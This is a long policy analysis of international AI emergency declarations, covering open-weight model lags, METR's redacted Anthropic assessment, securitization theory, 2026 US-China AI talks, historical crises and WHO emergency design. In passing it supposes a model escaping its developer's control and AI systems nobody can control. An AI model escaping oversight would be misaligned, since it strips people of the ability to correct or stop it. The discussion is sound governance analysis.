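In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long it took an open-weight model to match a given score after a public proprietary model reached it. Three other sources make similar comparisons: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI); an assessment by CAISI, an American government testing center; and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for the research group Epoch AI.

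| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | General ability | 130 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General ability | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Long simulated cyberattacks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Cyber ability | 6–7 months | Barry |
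| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | General ability | 64 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | General ability | 175 days | Raschka |

AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months in cyber ability. The lag seems to have shortened since then, though the sources use different tests.

These lags show that developers catch up quickly, but not that announcements are the cause. Most rivals were already trying to build better models, and would probably have reached many of the same scores without hearing of anyone else's success. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had observed. Neither company is likely to have needed the other's release as proof that such a model could be built, because developers plan and train these models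 over many months.

Rivals also need more than to know that a capability can be built. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). They ask what would happen to the gap between Chinese and American models if American companies slowed down. If distillation explains much of the catching up, rivals would slow down too, and a declaration would help them relatively little without access to the model.

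By the time an international body declared an emergency over a released model, rivals could have used the model for weeks and read its test results. They could learn more from a declaration over an unreleased model. If a rival needs six months to copy a capability that the developer would otherwise have kept private for another three, an early announcement could let the rival finish three months sooner. This assumes the rival could start work without seeing the model, which may be optimistic.

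### What Anthropic redacted

A recent case shows how a developer tries to reveal a conclusion without helping its competitors. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR saw internal data on released and unreleased models and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

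METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". So rivals learned that AI could greatly speed up AI research, but not exactly how Anthropic had done it. In the investment example, this changes the rival's estimate of its chance of success but not the cost of trying.

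Rivals probably learned little even from the conclusion. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic had already said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Anthropic added in the private version of the same document that a factor above 2 was plausible. Learning that the factor was "about 2" rather than "almost 2" should not change many investments. Leading rivals can also measure how much AI helps their own researchers.

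Yet some well-informed people were surprised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An official assessment can change minds even when the company has said something similar, perhaps because people discount what a company says about its own product. A declaration by an international body might be even more persuasive.

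Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted material makes a stronger case than the one METR could publish. A competitor could infer the same from the redactions, much as Flerov did from the missing articles, though Anthropic openly disclosed that it was withholding evidence.

Secrecy made the finding harder to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot use the redacted evidence to narrow that range. They also cannot tell how many of the redactions prevent a dangerous race and how many simply protect Anthropic's lead, because withholding the same details would do both. An international body that relied on a developer's private data would have this problem whenever it had to justify a declaration.

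### Can a warning make developers more careful?

A declaration would announce a danger as well as a capability, and the danger could deter rivals. Suppose the rival that sees a 70% chance of success now believes that a successful model has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that would cost the company $10 billion. Success is then worth only $2 billion on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), so trying is worth $1.4 billion and the rival stays out. If the chance of disaster is 10%, trying is worth $5.6 billion and the rival still invests.

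The same declaration could deter one rival from building a capability and encourage another, depending on who would suffer from it. News that a model had escaped its developer's control should worry anyone planning to build a similar one. News that a model could break into a foreign power grid would warn the country at risk, but it would also make the capability more attractive to a military.

In an encouraging example from biology, 38 scientists publicly warned in December 2024 against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules and might evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had been working toward such organisms and stopped. But nobody had yet built one, and there was much less money to be made from mirror bacteria than from advanced AI.

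Self-interest could sometimes be enough to stop a race between countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that either pause completely or race toward superintelligence with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that they could prefer a moratorium. Their choice depends on how much the winner gains and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing to a rival. The model also includes uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Proof that it is could remove a reason for caution, because a country confident of winning has more to gain from racing.

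Rivals may also be able to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither side has to trust the other's goodwill, because each does better by keeping the deal, but whether the pact works depends partly on how far ahead the leader is.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race in which firms would prefer to stop if the risk of disaster is high enough and their rivals stop too. A declaration could help by making the danger common knowledge. But if firms cannot reliably tell whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm keeps going while it waits for the others to quit. A declaration would not solve that problem unless someone could also check what the firms were doing.

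## Can emergency language about AI turn a shared danger into a race between states?

Emergency language about AI can push states toward a race, mainly when people see the danger as a rival getting ahead. Americans reacted that way when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and some did again when China's DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025. But alarm has also led rivals to cooperate, as after the Cuban missile crisis and the Chernobyl disaster. Both reactions appeared within two weeks in September 2026. President Trump responded to a call to slow AI development by saying he wanted to keep the American lead over China, then agreed with Chinese leader Xi Jinping to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

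### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts extraordinary measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, list its parts:

- a speaker, such as a president or an international body
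- something to protect, such as a nation or humanity
- a threat to its survival
- an audience that can accept or reject the claim
- extraordinary measures that go beyond ordinary politics

A declaration is therefore only an attempt at securitization. WHO's COVID-19 declaration, for example, persuaded few governments to take extraordinary measures at first. Under the theory, a government can also securitize an imaginary danger or fail to securitize a real one.

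Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can argue about costs and alternatives. Once an audience believes that survival is at stake, a government can act in secret, skip normal procedures and dismiss objections. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Wæver's warning that states may exploit this to expand their own power. However, ordinary politics can be too slow for a real emergency.

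Other scholars doubt how much the theory explains, according to E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*. One difficulty is that researchers can rarely observe an audience accepting a claim. If they infer acceptance from the measures that followed, they cannot use that acceptance to explain those measures.

### Ebola at the Security Council

More than 130 states co-sponsored the Security Council's Ebola resolution of 18 September 2014, and the UN set up its first emergency health mission the next day. Security language can involve presidents and armies, and armies have aircraft and engineers that health ministries lack. But the United States had already promised troops, so the resolution did not prompt the largest deployment.

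In the resolution, the council also asked governments to lift their general travel and border restrictions, but a second wave of restrictions followed in October. The council's authority evidently did not make governments much more willing to follow WHO's travel advice, and the resolution's grave wording may have weakened that advice.

Critics of treating disease as a security issue argue that it gives soldiers work that health workers do better and favors diseases that frighten rich countries over those that kill the most people. The 11 treatment units that American troops built in Liberia had treated only 28 Ebola patients by April 2015, mainly because the epidemic there declined before most of the units opened. Civilian builders might not have finished any sooner.

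A worse incident happened in August 2014, when Liberian security forces fired on residents protesting against the quarantine of West Point, a poor district of Monrovia. A teenage boy died. The shooting is evidence of the dangers of using soldiers to control an outbreak, but the council's choice of words could not have caused it, because the resolution came a month later.

Whatever harm it did, the resolution did not set states against each other, because no government gained anything from the virus. Emergency language about AI could do so, because governments that fear AI also want it.

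### Is the threat AI, or another country with AI?

An official who calls AI a threat to national survival may mean that the technology could do terrible harm, or that an adversary could use it to dominate. Restraint is a sensible response to the first threat, but the second can make going faster look like the only responsible choice.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found both ideas in 25 American texts about AI, including government documents, experts' statements and news articles. They labeled passages by theme and counted the labels. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20% of the labels were for regulation and under 2% were for militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 3% were for regulation and 11% were for militarization. That report mentioned China 696 times.

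The most likely explanation is that the commission's job was to write about national security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also suggest, more tentatively, that the Trump and Biden administrations had different political priorities. Their counts describe how officials write about AI but cannot show that the wording changed any policy.

Scientific and technical groups were more likely to present humanity as needing protection. In 2023, for example, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 essay, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner instead described the "free world" as threatened by rivals such as China. He wanted the United States to build a large lead and then use part of it to make AI safe.

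The race model in the previous section gives this idea some support, because a team with a larger lead can be more careful without falling behind. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would want to use its lead to improve safety. He also seemed to assume that China would not start a war to prevent an American victory. Both assumptions could be wrong, and a country that has raced to build a lead may find it hard to give up part of it.

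Fear of a rival can reduce a shared danger by accident. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of an American rule that makes companies protect their model weights from Chinese spies, which would also protect the weights from criminals and terrorists. They also point out that states gave up biological weapons for national security reasons before they negotiated the international ban. What a government does about a rival therefore matters, as well as whether it names one.

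### Safety, security and stability in China

China's central government has also presented AI as a security matter. Zeng (2021) argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that it did so to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Zeng thinks this helped persuade people at home but could make Chinese AI policy more nationalistic and inward-looking, which would hurt the industry the government wanted to build.

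A rival's success can lead a government to add rules rather than loosen them. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how the American chatbot made Chinese officials anxious about losing ground to the United States and about the security of their own political system. The government responded with rules for generative AI meant to preserve domestic stability. These rules seem to have more to do with political control than with catastrophic accidents.

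Translation could also complicate an international declaration. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) analyzed which words appear together in official texts from 2023 to 2025. The word most closely associated with safety was "health" in EU texts, "robustness" in American ones and "stability" in Chinese ones. If an international body announced an AI safety emergency, engineers in California might start testing their models while officials in Beijing prepared to control information.

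Guo and Zhang conclude that international coordination fails because governments lack a shared idea of what they are governing, not because they disagree over values. This seems too strong, since two governments could lack a shared definition of safety and still agree that nobody should use a certain model to make a nerve agent.

### Is there a race?

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing toward such a system or toward superintelligence, which would be far more capable. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and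 promoted by US-associated actors".

A similar argument, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is that the real race is between mostly American companies, and that many prominent people who warn about China would gain from the investment and looser rules such warnings can bring.

Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a government set on winning at any cost would be unlikely to do. This evidence is useful but incomplete, since a secret Chinese program would not show up in public statements. The short lag of China's open-weight models shows that Chinese companies compete hard, but not that their government is racing toward superintelligence.

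Chinese leaders have also called for international rules. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a speech Xi gave in Shanghai in July 2026 about building a fair system of global AI governance. The institute campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has an interest in finding such signals. A government that is behind in AI may also favor rules partly because they would slow the country that is ahead.

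Talk of a race can affect policy whether or not a race exists. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and companies, particularly in the United States and China, use national security to argue that rules would slow their own developers and help the other side. Rendall and colleagues fear that China could feel compelled to race if the American claim of a race becomes widely accepted, which would make the claim true.

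### Two weeks in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI companies should slow down to let safety measures catch up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that when Trump was asked about this the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland, he said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was needed but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

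Much of this official American response to Amodei's prominent warning about AI was about China. But Trump had talked about winning long before the warning, and his administration's 2025 AI plan was called *Winning the Race*. The warning therefore did not create the race rhetoric, but it did not replace it either.

Trump hosted Xi at the White House on 24 September. That day, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, even as Trump rejected guardrails in public. Two days later, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted official announcements in which both governments said they had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and had agreed to establish a channel for incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence",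 the name Trump prefers, while the Chinese text called it AI.

The agreement was modest. *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (ChinaFile, 2026) notes that the leaders did not resolve their competition over technology. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, so it is hard to say whether the warnings earlier that month had any influence.

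In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China should each be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving their own models. The two governments also planned to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November neither had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

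### What Sputnik and DeepSeek changed

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The satellite was harmless, but the rocket that carried it could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. President Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not add to his worries about national security. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings in November and treated the launch as evidence that the country had fallen behind, and his more alarming view prevailed with the public.

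Within a year of Sputnik's launch, Congress had more than tripled the National Science Foundation's budget to $134 million, created NASA, and passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided roughly $1 billion over four years for teaching and student loans. NASA's spending later rose from $145 million in 1959 to about $5.9 billion in 1966, but most of that growth came after President Kennedy's 1961 decision to send people to the Moon, so Sputnik does not explain all of it.

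Much of this spending was useful, since it trained scientists and paid for research. But the same fear led many Americans to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By late 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles. The United States still went on to deploy about 1,000 missiles of a new type.

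Restraint was still possible after Sputnik. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 and did not resume for almost three years.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 model "AI's Sputnik moment" in January 2025, and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. R1's effect on spending is much harder to find than Sputnik's. More than two weeks before its release, Microsoft had announced plans to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers that financial year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center project, the day after the release, but they must have planned it earlier. Trump signed his order to remove barriers to American AI leadership on 23 January, before the fall in Nvidia's shares brought DeepSeek to most people's attention.

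DeepSeek may have had more influence on rules for selling chips, though any effect lasted less than a year. Members of Congress cited it when they asked for tighter controls, and in April 2025 the government restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits. The government reversed that decision in July and allowed sales of a better chip, the H200, in December.

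Sputnik showed what a hostile power's rockets could do, and R1 was a good product from a foreign company. Neither event was mainly a warning about a danger both sides faced, so they are better evidence of how governments react to a rival's progress than of how they would react to an AI emergency.

### Crises that led to agreements

Chernobyl is the closest of the cooperative cases to an international emergency declaration. A reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, states adopted two conventions. One covers emergency assistance. The other requires states to notify others of accidents that could spread dangerous radiation across borders, and it took effect a month after it was adopted.

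Governments could move so fast partly because they committed to little. They did not have to close any reactors, and reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon remained voluntary. They did not agree on a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on early warning during the Cold War, for a technology closely related to their weapons.

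During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive and decode, and a mistake could have started a nuclear war. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. In August, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The crisis was only one cause of the treaty. Negotiators had been discussing a ban since 1958, and radioactive fallout had already alarmed the public. The arms race continued after the agreements. Both countries kept testing underground, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 3,300 warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in 1986. Soviet leaders had seen both the danger of war and the disadvantage of being weaker.

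Countries went further to protect the ozone layer. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, the industrial gases suspected of causing it, and they later tightened the cuts into a phaseout. The alarm sped up work that had already begun. Scientists had warned about these gases since 1974, and governments had signed a framework treaty two months before the British report.

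### Why do some alarms lead to races?

| Event | Who raised the alarm | Did rivals share the danger? | Was the capability an advantage? | Was there a joint remedy? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | American politicians and press | Only the risk of war | Yes | Little | Mostly a race |
| DeepSeek | American investors and politicians | Hardly | Yes | No | Race rhetoric and brief limits on chips |
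| Cuban missile crisis | Both governments | Yes | Yes | Partial | A hotline, a test ban and more weapons |
| Chernobyl | Swedish monitors, then Soviet officials | Yes | Not the accident | Yes | Treaties on warning and assistance |
| Ozone hole | Scientists | Yes | Very little | Yes | Cuts in production |

The clearest pattern is that states cooperated when they shared a danger and could do something specific about it. They seem to have cooperated less when the dangerous capability also gave them an advantage. No country wanted a reactor explosion or a hole in the ozone layer, and manufacturers could develop substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone. Both superpowers valued nuclear weapons, so they agreed on safer ways to compete but kept competing.

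The speaker seems to matter less. Scientists helped win controls on the gases, but leading scientists called for international control of atomic energy after 1945 and did not get it. In *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in*, a study of the bomb, Rendall (2026) writes that President Truman was only half persuaded and that Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had come to rely on the weapons, and giving them up had become difficult.

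Nathan Sears reached a similar conclusion in a doctoral dissertation on atomic energy, biological weapons and AI. According to the abstract in *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, a memorial post, attempts to protect humanity fail when great powers fear each other more than the common threat. Three things affect which fear is stronger: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence, and what leaders believe about the threat. The balance between the United States and China in AI is changing quickly, so on this theory attempts to protect humanity from AI are more likely to fail.

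The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that not every treaty succeeds. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program, which other countries could not easily detect because the convention had no inspections. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that no attempt to have nuclear weapons or climate change treated as a threat to all humanity has succeeded. By that stricter standard, the test ban was at most a partial success.

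Five cases cannot establish which of the table's four conditions matters most, because even if each condition could only be present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations. The conditions also tend to occur together, since people are likelier to look for a joint remedy to a danger that everyone shares. These are famous cases with known outcomes, and a researcher who started with all the alarms that states ignored might find a different pattern. None of the five involved an emergency declaration by an international body, so they are evidence about how states interpret danger but not about what a declaration adds.

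With those limits, the Cuban missile crisis seems the best guide to AI. The United States and China would both suffer from an AI system that nobody could control, but both see advanced AI as a source of wealth and military power. We should therefore expect an alarm to produce a hotline between them sooner than a halt in development. Chernobyl may be too hopeful a comparison, because governments could report reactor accidents without revealing how their weapons worked. An AI incident might involve a model that a country uses for both business and defense, so a warning could reveal to a rival how that model works.

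Rivals can still share ways to prevent accidents. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Sharing it did not require trust or an end to the arms race, because neither side would have gained from the other losing control of a warhead.

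## How can a declaration bring help while doing less harm?

A declaration would probably do less harm if it did not have to raise money, guide governments and warn the public all at once. Agreeing on funding in advance looks like the most useful change, although badly chosen conditions can delay payment for months, as happened with the World Bank's pandemic bonds. Graded alerts and end dates would make declarations more informative but do little to prevent travel bans. In an AI emergency, it may be safer to first warn the people who can fix the problem, then tell everyone else how to protect themselves, and publish the full details later.

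### Graded alerts

A scale with several levels would let WHO warn about small outbreaks earlier and show when an old emergency had worsened, as polio did in 2024.

In 2015, a panel that reviewed the Ebola response suggested adding a level below the PHEIC, and another review endorsed the idea a year later. After COVID-19, some governments proposed a traffic-light system. Negotiators reduced this to an "early action alert", which would have provided only information and non-binding advice. They then dropped the alert and added the pandemic emergency instead.

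Zhang and Guo argue in *To tier or not to tier* that this was the right choice. WHO already tells governments about smaller events on its Event Information Site and tells the public about them in its Disease Outbreak News. In 2021, another review concluded that a formal intermediate level would not solve the main problem, which was that governments failed to act. Even a PHEIC did not give countries fair access to mpox vaccines, so a weaker alert probably wouldn't either. These are good reasons not to expect much help from a lower level, but it could still give people clearer information.

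Worsnop raises a different objection, that any WHO alert about a serious outbreak might provoke travel bans. WHO graded the West African Ebola epidemic internally in 2014, and only two states imposed excess barriers before the PHEIC. This is weak evidence against the objection, because the grades attracted little attention. An alert that attracts too little attention to provoke bans may also attract too little to bring in money.

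Since 1990, nuclear regulators have used a graded scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. It runs from 1 to 7, and each step is about ten times as severe as the one below. The country where an accident happens normally chooses the rating, often with poor information. Japan's regulator rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the accident began. Chernobyl had the same rating, although the regulator estimated that Fukushima had released only about a tenth as much radiation.

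The low early rating did not prevent an evacuation, because the scale is for explaining events to the public, not for determining the response. Japan ordered everyone within 20 kilometers to leave while the rating was still 4. By contrast, governments usually linked their COVID-19 alert levels to recommended or compulsory measures, according to *COVID-19 alert level systems*. People then know what to do, but officials have a reason to hesitate if raising the level would close schools. After the H1N1 pandemic, WHO separated its global influenza phases from the measures that countries take at home.

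### Confidential notice

Warning governments privately could give them time to prepare before voters demand a travel ban. It could also make countries more willing to report outbreaks. The current text of WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* sets out when WHO can share what a government has told it. Apart from a PHEIC, WHO can inform other states in these situations:

- it has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally
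- control measures are unlikely to work, or the affected country cannot carry them out
- the movement of people or goods calls for immediate international controls

WHO must consult the affected government about any plan to share the information. If that government refuses WHO's help, WHO should tell other states what it knows when the risk is large enough. Before the 2024 amendments, WHO was allowed but not instructed to do this.

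A warning is harder to keep confidential when more organizations receive it. Suppose each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking it on any given day. If 20 organizations know, the chance of a leak within ten days is about 18%. If all 196 parties to the IHR know, it is about 86%. The regulations partly allow for this. Once WHO has shared a report with governments, it may also inform the public if other information about the event is already public and people need a reliable account.

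Secrecy does harm even if nobody leaks, because people who do not know about a danger cannot protect themselves, and a government can use confidentiality to hide its own mistakes. WHO can therefore also use reports from other sources, such as doctors or journalists. It must ask the affected government to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give an initial reply. An international AI body would need a similar right to follow up reports from outside researchers and company employees.

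### Money agreed in advance

Donors took about five months to pay the first billion dollars after each of the two large Ebola declarations. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) discusses how to avoid such delays with a trigger, a set of conditions agreed beforehand that releases money once an event meets them. If the conditions use reported figures, such as confirmed deaths, a fund can pay within days or weeks, whereas insurance that requires proof of losses can take months or years.

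The World Bank launched its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2017 because donors had been so slow in 2014. Investors bought bonds and agreed to lose money if an epidemic met certain conditions. This insurance paid nothing for the Kivu epidemic, because it covered only epidemics that spread to several countries and nearly all the cases were in the DRC. A separate pool of cash with looser rules did pay.

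COVID-19 did not meet all seven of the bonds' conditions until 17 April 2020, 11 weeks after WHO declared a PHEIC. The bonds paid out $195.84 million, according to Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing*. The last of the money did not reach the recipient countries until the end of September. An outbreak that doubles every 20 days, as Ebola cases did in the DRC in July 2026, grows about fifteenfold in 11 weeks. One condition was a growth rate that outsiders found hard to check. Madhav and colleagues suggest it may have been included to reassure investors that an epidemic was still getting worse before they lost their money.

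Meenan notes that the facility paid out more than the public money invested in it, so the bonds were not a complete failure. But the facility paid only after there was proof that an epidemic was large, and so missed the period when money could have done the most good.

A PHEIC would be a much simpler trigger. It would have released money for COVID-19 in January 2020 and for the Kivu epidemic in July 2019, although that outbreak had begun almost a year earlier. But Madhav and colleagues warn that officials might become more or less willing to declare an emergency if a payment depended on it. The problem would be worse if the organization making the declaration also received the money. A fund could reduce this conflict by paying affected countries and charities instead of WHO. It could also pay when an outbreak passed a fixed size, even without a declaration.

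Even funds designed for speed still require people to approve spending. In June 2024, Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, launched a $500 million fund to secure vaccines within days of a PHEIC, but a committee makes the final decision. The Pandemic Fund's 2026 Ebola package required its board's approval and, allAfrica reported, requests from countries. These checks protect against spending money because of a careless declaration, but they make it harder for a health ministry to plan on receiving any.

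Africa CDC offers a regional alternative to WHO declarations. In 2022, African leaders gave it the power to declare a "public health emergency of continental security". It first did so for mpox in August 2024, one day before WHO declared its own emergency. Evaborhene (2026), in *From PHEIC to PHECs*, credits the African declaration with quickly mobilizing resources, including $10.4 million from the African Union and an agreement to distribute 200,000 vaccine doses. These amounts are small, and WHO's declaration may have helped too. Evaborhene recommends several levels of continental emergency and closer links to African funds. A regional body can still act when a disease has faded elsewhere, but Zhang and Guo worry that regional alerts could divide the international response.

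Guaranteed money could also encourage governments to report outbreaks. In the invented example from the section on travel bans, reporting an outbreak cost a country a net $90 million, compared with an expected $75 million for hiding it. If a fund promised another $20 million to governments that report promptly, reporting would cost $70 million, less than hiding the outbreak. But if the fund were badly designed, a government might delay control measures until the outbreak is large enough to qualify. Madhav and colleagues think it more plausible that governments would look harder for cases.

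### Can WHO make travel bans more costly?

If a government's excess barriers stop travelers or goods, or delay them for more than 24 hours, existing IHR rules generally require it to inform WHO within 48 hours and review the barriers within three months. A country harmed by the barriers can ask for talks, but both sides must keep what they share in those talks confidential unless they agree otherwise.

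Worsnop would prefer WHO to name states that ignore its advice. Naming them could damage their reputations, help affected countries justify retaliation, and mobilize local businesses hurt by a state's ban, such as importers. WHO could also lose money or cooperation from the states it criticizes.

Formal penalties seem even less likely. WHO's *Reference document* (2023) lists the changes governments proposed to the IHR, including deleting "non-binding" from the definitions of WHO's recommendations, but the final text kept the word. Binding advice would also be risky if WHO were wrong about a new disease.

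The 2026 Ebola epidemic was a small test of whether public pressure can get travel restrictions lifted. In July, Africa CDC urged the United States to remove Uganda from its entry ban, noting that all 836 known contacts had completed their monitoring (Xinhua, *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda*, 2026). The United States was still enforcing restrictions in late October.

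Other governments did relax their rules in November. New Vision's *UAE eases Ebola-related travel restrictions on Ugandans* (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates had begun to admit Ugandans who had been outside Uganda for at least 21 days. AllAfrica's *Africa CDC Welcomes Qatar's Decision to Lift Ebola-Related Travel and Visa Restrictions* (2026) reported that Qatar had lifted its restrictions entirely, and that Africa CDC praised the Ugandan foreign ministry's "sustained engagement" with Qatari officials. Quiet diplomacy may work better than public criticism, but both governments might have relaxed their rules anyway, because Uganda's outbreak had ended months earlier.

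Another option is to make bans less rewarding for politicians. Worsnop suggests that WHO explain to the public, not just governments, that bans do little to stop a disease from spreading. If voters believed this, a ban would no longer do much to protect a government from blame. WHO could do this without new powers, but it would have to be honest about the risks, since infected travelers reached Kenya and Nigeria in 2026.

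Governments could also agree before an outbreak on when travel restrictions are justified. Madhav and colleagues argue that this might prevent hasty reactions that in effect punish a country for finding a disease early. They cite South Africa, which suffered after being the first to detect and report the omicron variant of COVID-19. Such an agreement would be easiest to negotiate when nobody knows which country will have the next outbreak, but governments could still break it under pressure from voters.

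### End dates

An end date is meant to keep a declaration's signal from weakening over time, because officials must decide to renew the emergency if they want it to continue. Under the IHR, temporary recommendations already expire after three months unless WHO renews them, and they cannot continue beyond the second annual meeting of WHO's members after the declaration. Yet WHO was still extending its polio recommendations in 2026, 12 years after it declared polio an emergency, so a written limit is not enough.

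A PHEIC has no set end date. The Director-General ends it when the event no longer meets the definition, which leaves a lot of room for judgment. Standing recommendations, the longer-term advice that can follow a PHEIC, have no time limit in the IHR. The Director-General chose to set one for COVID-19 and mpox, according to ASIL Insights (2024), a publication of the American Society of International Law.

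A measurable condition for ending an emergency is harder to interpret loosely. Health authorities typically declare an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new linked case, and anyone who follows the case reports can check the count. WHO could announce such a condition when it declares an emergency. But a fixed rule may not suit some events. For example, no similar count could show that a stolen AI model had stopped being dangerous.

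End dates on travel bans have not worked well. In May 2026 the United States announced a 30-day Ebola travel ban, and five months later it was still enforcing restrictions. An end date probably helps only if officials have to publish a reason for each renewal and say what would persuade them to lift the ban.

### Announce the protection, withhold the method

AI emergencies need another safeguard, because attackers can learn from a warning. Security researchers commonly handle this risk through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and sets a deadline, often 90 days. The maker prepares a fix, and the public learns which product to update. If the maker misses the deadline, the researcher may publish anyway, so the maker cannot keep the flaw secret forever.

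The researcher Dan Kaminsky used a version of this approach in 2008 after discovering a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Several companies released fixes together on 8 July, and Kaminsky planned to withhold the details for about a month. After 13 days, another researcher publicly guessed how the flaw worked, and a security company accidentally published confirmation. Secrecy gave many organizations almost two weeks to install the fix, but the announcement also gave skilled people clues about where to find the flaw.

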